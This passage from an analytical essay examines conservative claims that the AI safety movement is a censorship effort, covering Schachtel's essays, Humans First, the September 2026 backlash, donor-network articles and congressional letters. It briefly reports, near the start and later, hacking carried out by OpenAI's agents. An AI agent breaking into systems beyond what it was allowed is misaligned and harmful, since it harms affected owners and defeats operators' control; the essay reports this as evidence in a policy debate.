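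Even if he is right about the answers, the conclusion does not follow. A company can have biased rules about gender and also do honest research on whether its models will obey their operators. Schachtel called the danger of models disobeying "largely a distraction". The hacking by OpenAI's agents has since made that claim much harder to defend, because the hacking had nothing to do with anyone's opinions.

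Schachtel acknowledged that some people in the field sincerely feared superintelligence. He thought they were still useful to the censors, because demands to halt all AI research made demands to control what AI may say look moderate. Political movements sometimes work this way, but Schachtel named no restriction on speech that anyone had won like this. People who want a treaty to stop AI development also have little reason to care how a chatbot discusses voter identification.

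In the best part of the essay, Schachtel predicted that a future progressive president would work quietly with AI companies, and that thousands of small changes to training data and safety rules would turn disagreement about climate or elections into forbidden speech. Nobody should dismiss this after what the Biden White House did with Facebook. But the danger does not depend on the AI safety movement or on which party holds power, as Missouri's letters about the ranking of presidents showed.

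### The attack on Humans First

Schachtel's second target was Humans First, a group that calls itself nonpartisan and campaigns for AI legislation through town halls and in the states. His *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, published in The Dossier, called the group a "censorship vehicle" that effective altruists had disguised as a popular movement to win over conservatives. Sacks, still a White House adviser, shared the piece on X in March 2026.

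People who objected to the post quoted Sacks as calling the group a "censorship power play", but the phrase comes from Schachtel's essay. Schachtel was describing the policy agenda of effective altruism as a whole, which he said most conservatives would see as "a censorship power play dressed up in safety language". Sacks adopted the accusation by promoting it, so Schachtel's authorship doesn't excuse him. He criticised the group, as officials may do with a private organisation, but did not threaten it with any official action.

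Schachtel made factual claims about the group's founders and its money. He wrote that Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal incorporated Humans First in California while working at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that studies catastrophic risks, and set up a companion lobbying body two months later. The tie is probably closer than he suggested, since Zhang co-founded the Center. If the group presented itself as a movement of ordinary people without disclosing the tie, conservatives who joined had a right to be annoyed.

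The claim about money is weaker. The subtitle says that "pro-censorship billionaires" funded Humans First, but the essay identifies no grant to the group. Its only figure is the more than $12 million that Moskovitz's foundation gave to the Center for AI Safety. The Center may have supported the new group with money or paid staff time, but the Center's own funding does not show that it did.

Schachtel also conflated two projects, Humans First and the Pro-Human AI Declaration. He wrote that the organisers had got Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist who hosts the programme War Room, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck to sign "the founding document", but by his own later account the two men signed the declaration. The declaration came out of a meeting of about 90 political and civic leaders in New Orleans in January 2026, after private talks arranged by Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute,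 another AI safety group. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, signed it too. The link between the two projects is Joe Allen, a War Room correspondent who attended the meetings and became a co-founder of Humans First.

The charge of censorship has the least support. Schachtel said that the group wanted "content governance standards", but he quoted no bill or proposal that would restrict what a chatbot may say. The legislation he mentioned was a set of state-level bills of rights for AI. One of these bills might contain a clause about harmful content, but he cited none, so his case rests on who the founders know and who funds their employer.

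### September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published a long essay arguing that the industry had to slow down. Chipmakers' shares fell the following Monday, and President Trump wrote that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Within days conservatives were making at least four different complaints about AI safety, often together.

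One charge was regulatory capture. Strom (2026), in *The 'Anti-AI' Panic Is Led by...AI Companies*, argued on Hot Air that the companies were stirring up fear to win regulation, limit competition and secure bailouts. Hallas (2026), in *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls*, reported critics' warnings that new rules would push aside companies that favour open-source models, which anyone can download and change. This view doesn't require believing that anyone wants to censor anything. Whether it is right depends on whether a given rule costs small developers more than it costs the companies that asked for it.

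The argument about China does not depend on bad motives, since even a sincere safety campaign could slow American developers while Chinese ones carried on. Amodei himself warned that China might become dominant if the United States held back and China broke its side of a bargain. The dispute is over whether a slowdown could be made to bind both countries. Trump went further and denied the danger, telling the head of the chipmaker Nvidia that "the whole thing is a hoax".

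Dislike of effective altruism is mostly about values. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that a memo by a Trump political adviser circulated in the White House that month. The adviser accused the movement of preferring "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and of having built "the AI-doom pipeline". The shrimp are a reference to effective altruists who worry about animal suffering. The adviser also placed Amodei among the network's founders, though Amodei says he is not a member. Forlini cites a survey in which 70 per cent of the movement's members leaned left, so conservatives were not wrong to see political opponents there. The Pentagon had a separate dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models without restrictions. That dispute concerned weapons and surveillance and did not involve anyone's right to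 speak.

Many people on the left also dislike the movement. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, wrote in The New Republic that it had given Silicon Valley's elite a justification for hoarding wealth. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, urged Tech Policy Press readers to treat the chief executives' apocalyptic talk as misdirection. Neither argument depended on the Twitter Files, so some hostility to AI safety arose independently of the campaign against disinformation research.

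Only the censorship charge is about what a person or a chatbot may say. Mollie Hemingway, editor-in-chief of The Federalist, combined it with the other charges on Fox News. The Federalist had helped to popularise the idea of a censorship-industrial complex in 2023. According to the transcript in LaChance (2026), *Mollie Hemingway*, she first said that Amodei could simply slow down his own company if he believed his warnings, and then that leading companies wanted regulation to keep out smaller ones. She said the "six or seven top AI oligarchs" were all aligned with the Democrats, and concluded from this that they were seeking control after Trump so that they could "engage in ongoing censorship".

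Parts of the charge are sound. Critics can reasonably ask why Amodei keeps building the technology he fears, although if one company stopped alone, its rivals would continue. Regulatory capture could also make censorship easier, as Andreessen had warned, because officials would have only a few companies to control. Hemingway herself said that concern about AI was legitimate.

Musk, who runs one of the largest AI companies, had called for slower AI development that September, as had Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. A plan to censor conservatives after Trump is a poor explanation for a position Musk shares, since he was the biggest donor on Trump's side in 2024 and gave journalists the Twitter Files. Hemingway gave no example of a proposed rule that would restrict speech, so her charge of censorship rested entirely on her view of the companies' motives.

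Strom (2026), *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID*, then likened fear of AI to earlier alarms and argued that such panics lead to controls that benefit elites. Sacks used the same history three days after Hemingway's remarks spread online. In his post on "Trust & Safety 2.0", he said the new censorship would operate through outside evaluators whom a company could not fire. He said they would go to the press whenever they did not get their way, and reporters would celebrate them as whistleblowers.

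Someone who can cause a scandal and cannot lose their job has a lot of power, but the method Sacks described is publicity. Telling a newspaper that a model is dangerous doesn't remove anyone's speech, and the company can respond publicly. Using the threat of a scandal to make a company suppress lawful political answers would be a kind of censorship. Sacks predicted that evaluators would do this, citing the history of social media.

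### Tracing the network by job and donation

In October 2026 The Stanford Review, which had earlier accused the Stanford Internet Observatory of censorship, published its own account of the network. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleged a "premeditated effort" to use that summer's events to win support for a slowdown. Those events included the hacking by OpenAI's agents and an open letter of 28 July, in which about 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies asked the government to slow automated AI development.

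Wang looked at two non-profits that had helped organise the letter, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. One of Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley, had spoken at an effective altruism conference in 2016. Hedley was later a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX foundation. Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, had given money to a political group that got most of its funds from Public First, an organisation financed mainly by Anthropic.

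These ties are real, and Hedley's are close, but others are weak. Wang connected Adler to effective altruism partly through a job at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress and is therefore an unlikely place to recruit supporters of a slowdown. A donation to the same cause as Anthropic shows a shared preference, which a donor can have without any dealings with the company.

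The letter listed both non-profits as its organisers, so they did not hide their role. Their organising it also doesn't explain why 1,300 people signed, many of whom earn their living from the technology they wanted to slow. To show premeditation, Wang would have needed evidence of a plan made before the hacking. The article cited a bill on AI shutdown that Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who had accepted donations from Anthropic, introduced only two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident. That is fast, but a short bill can be written quickly, and members of Congress like to be the first to act on an issue.

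### Letters and subpoenas

There is little sign that AI safety groups have faced the subpoenas, lawsuits and records requests that the disinformation researchers faced. As of early December 2026, there was no public record of a committee subpoenaing one over alleged censorship, or of a lawsuit against one based on the legal theory used in *Hines v. Stamos*. A committee could have made a request that neither side has disclosed.

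The nearest step by a member of Congress was a November 2024 letter from Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, to Attorney General Merrick Garland about foreign influence on American AI policy. Cruz asked whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, should have registered as a foreign agent. American law requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government or other foreign principal to register.

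Cruz's committee has elsewhere accused officials of turning from social media to AI to control speech, so he knew the censorship argument well. But his letter raised a different legal question, which did not depend on what the Centre worked on. A letter to the Justice Department also burdens a group far less than a subpoena does. Nothing public shows that the department acted on Cruz's letter, even after Trump returned to office.

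In July 2026 the Republican-led House Ways and Means Committee subpoenaed The People's Forum, a left-wing non-profit in New York, for records of its donors, grant recipients and contacts with foreign bodies (Sundaram 2026, *The People's Forum, NYC-based activist group, hit with House subpoena*). The committee's chairman said he was investigating Chinese influence. A committee could try something similar with AI safety groups, because Tallinn is Estonian and some of the groups work closely with the British government.

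OpenAI subpoenaed a few AI safety groups in 2025 while defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk. It demanded documents from several non-profits that had criticised its plans to restructure, including Encode, and said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind them. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, called this intimidation. The episode had no connection with the theory of censorship, but, as at Stanford, a small organisation had to spend time and money on lawyers without anyone proving anything against it.

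Several things may explain why the older methods have been used so little against AI safety groups. Private donors fund most of these groups, so there are few federal grants to cancel, and private non-profits do not have to answer public-records requests. A lawsuit also needs a plaintiff. The Election Integrity Partnership's tickets contained people's posts, which gave Jill Hines and Jim Hoft something to cite in their lawsuit, but a group that tests whether a model can break into a computer network keeps no file on anyone's opinions. Still, Schachtel has urged legislators to use their "leverage" to hold the AI safety movement accountable.

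### Conservatives who want safeguards

The AI safety movement also has allies on the right, which the disinformation researchers mostly lacked. Bannon and Beck have warned for years about Silicon Valley's power over ordinary people and about transhumanism, the ambition to remake human beings with technology. Schachtel accepted that their views might be genuine and came from a conservative and biblical outlook, but he argued that effective altruists had "harvested" opinions they had not created.

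That is a large concession, because if the opinions came first, donors did not manufacture them. Most coalitions begin by recruiting people who already agree. Bannon also starts from the distrust of technology executives that drives the charge of censorship. He concludes that these executives need rules, but Sacks thinks the rules would serve the same elite.

Republicans in Congress were divided too. Jay Obernolte of California introduced a revised bill on advanced AI in July 2026, on the same day Lieu introduced his. Public First Action, a political group that supports AI safeguards, had already announced a $15 million project to build support among Republicans and conservatives, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*.

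Both sides can cite the project. It shows that advocates of safeguards think they can persuade conservatives, which would be strange if they wanted to silence them. But according to Wang, most of the group's money comes from Anthropic, so a company with a direct interest in AI regulation is paying to create conservative demand for it. Sacks's complaint about regulatory capture applies better to this funding than to anything Schachtel found at Humans First.
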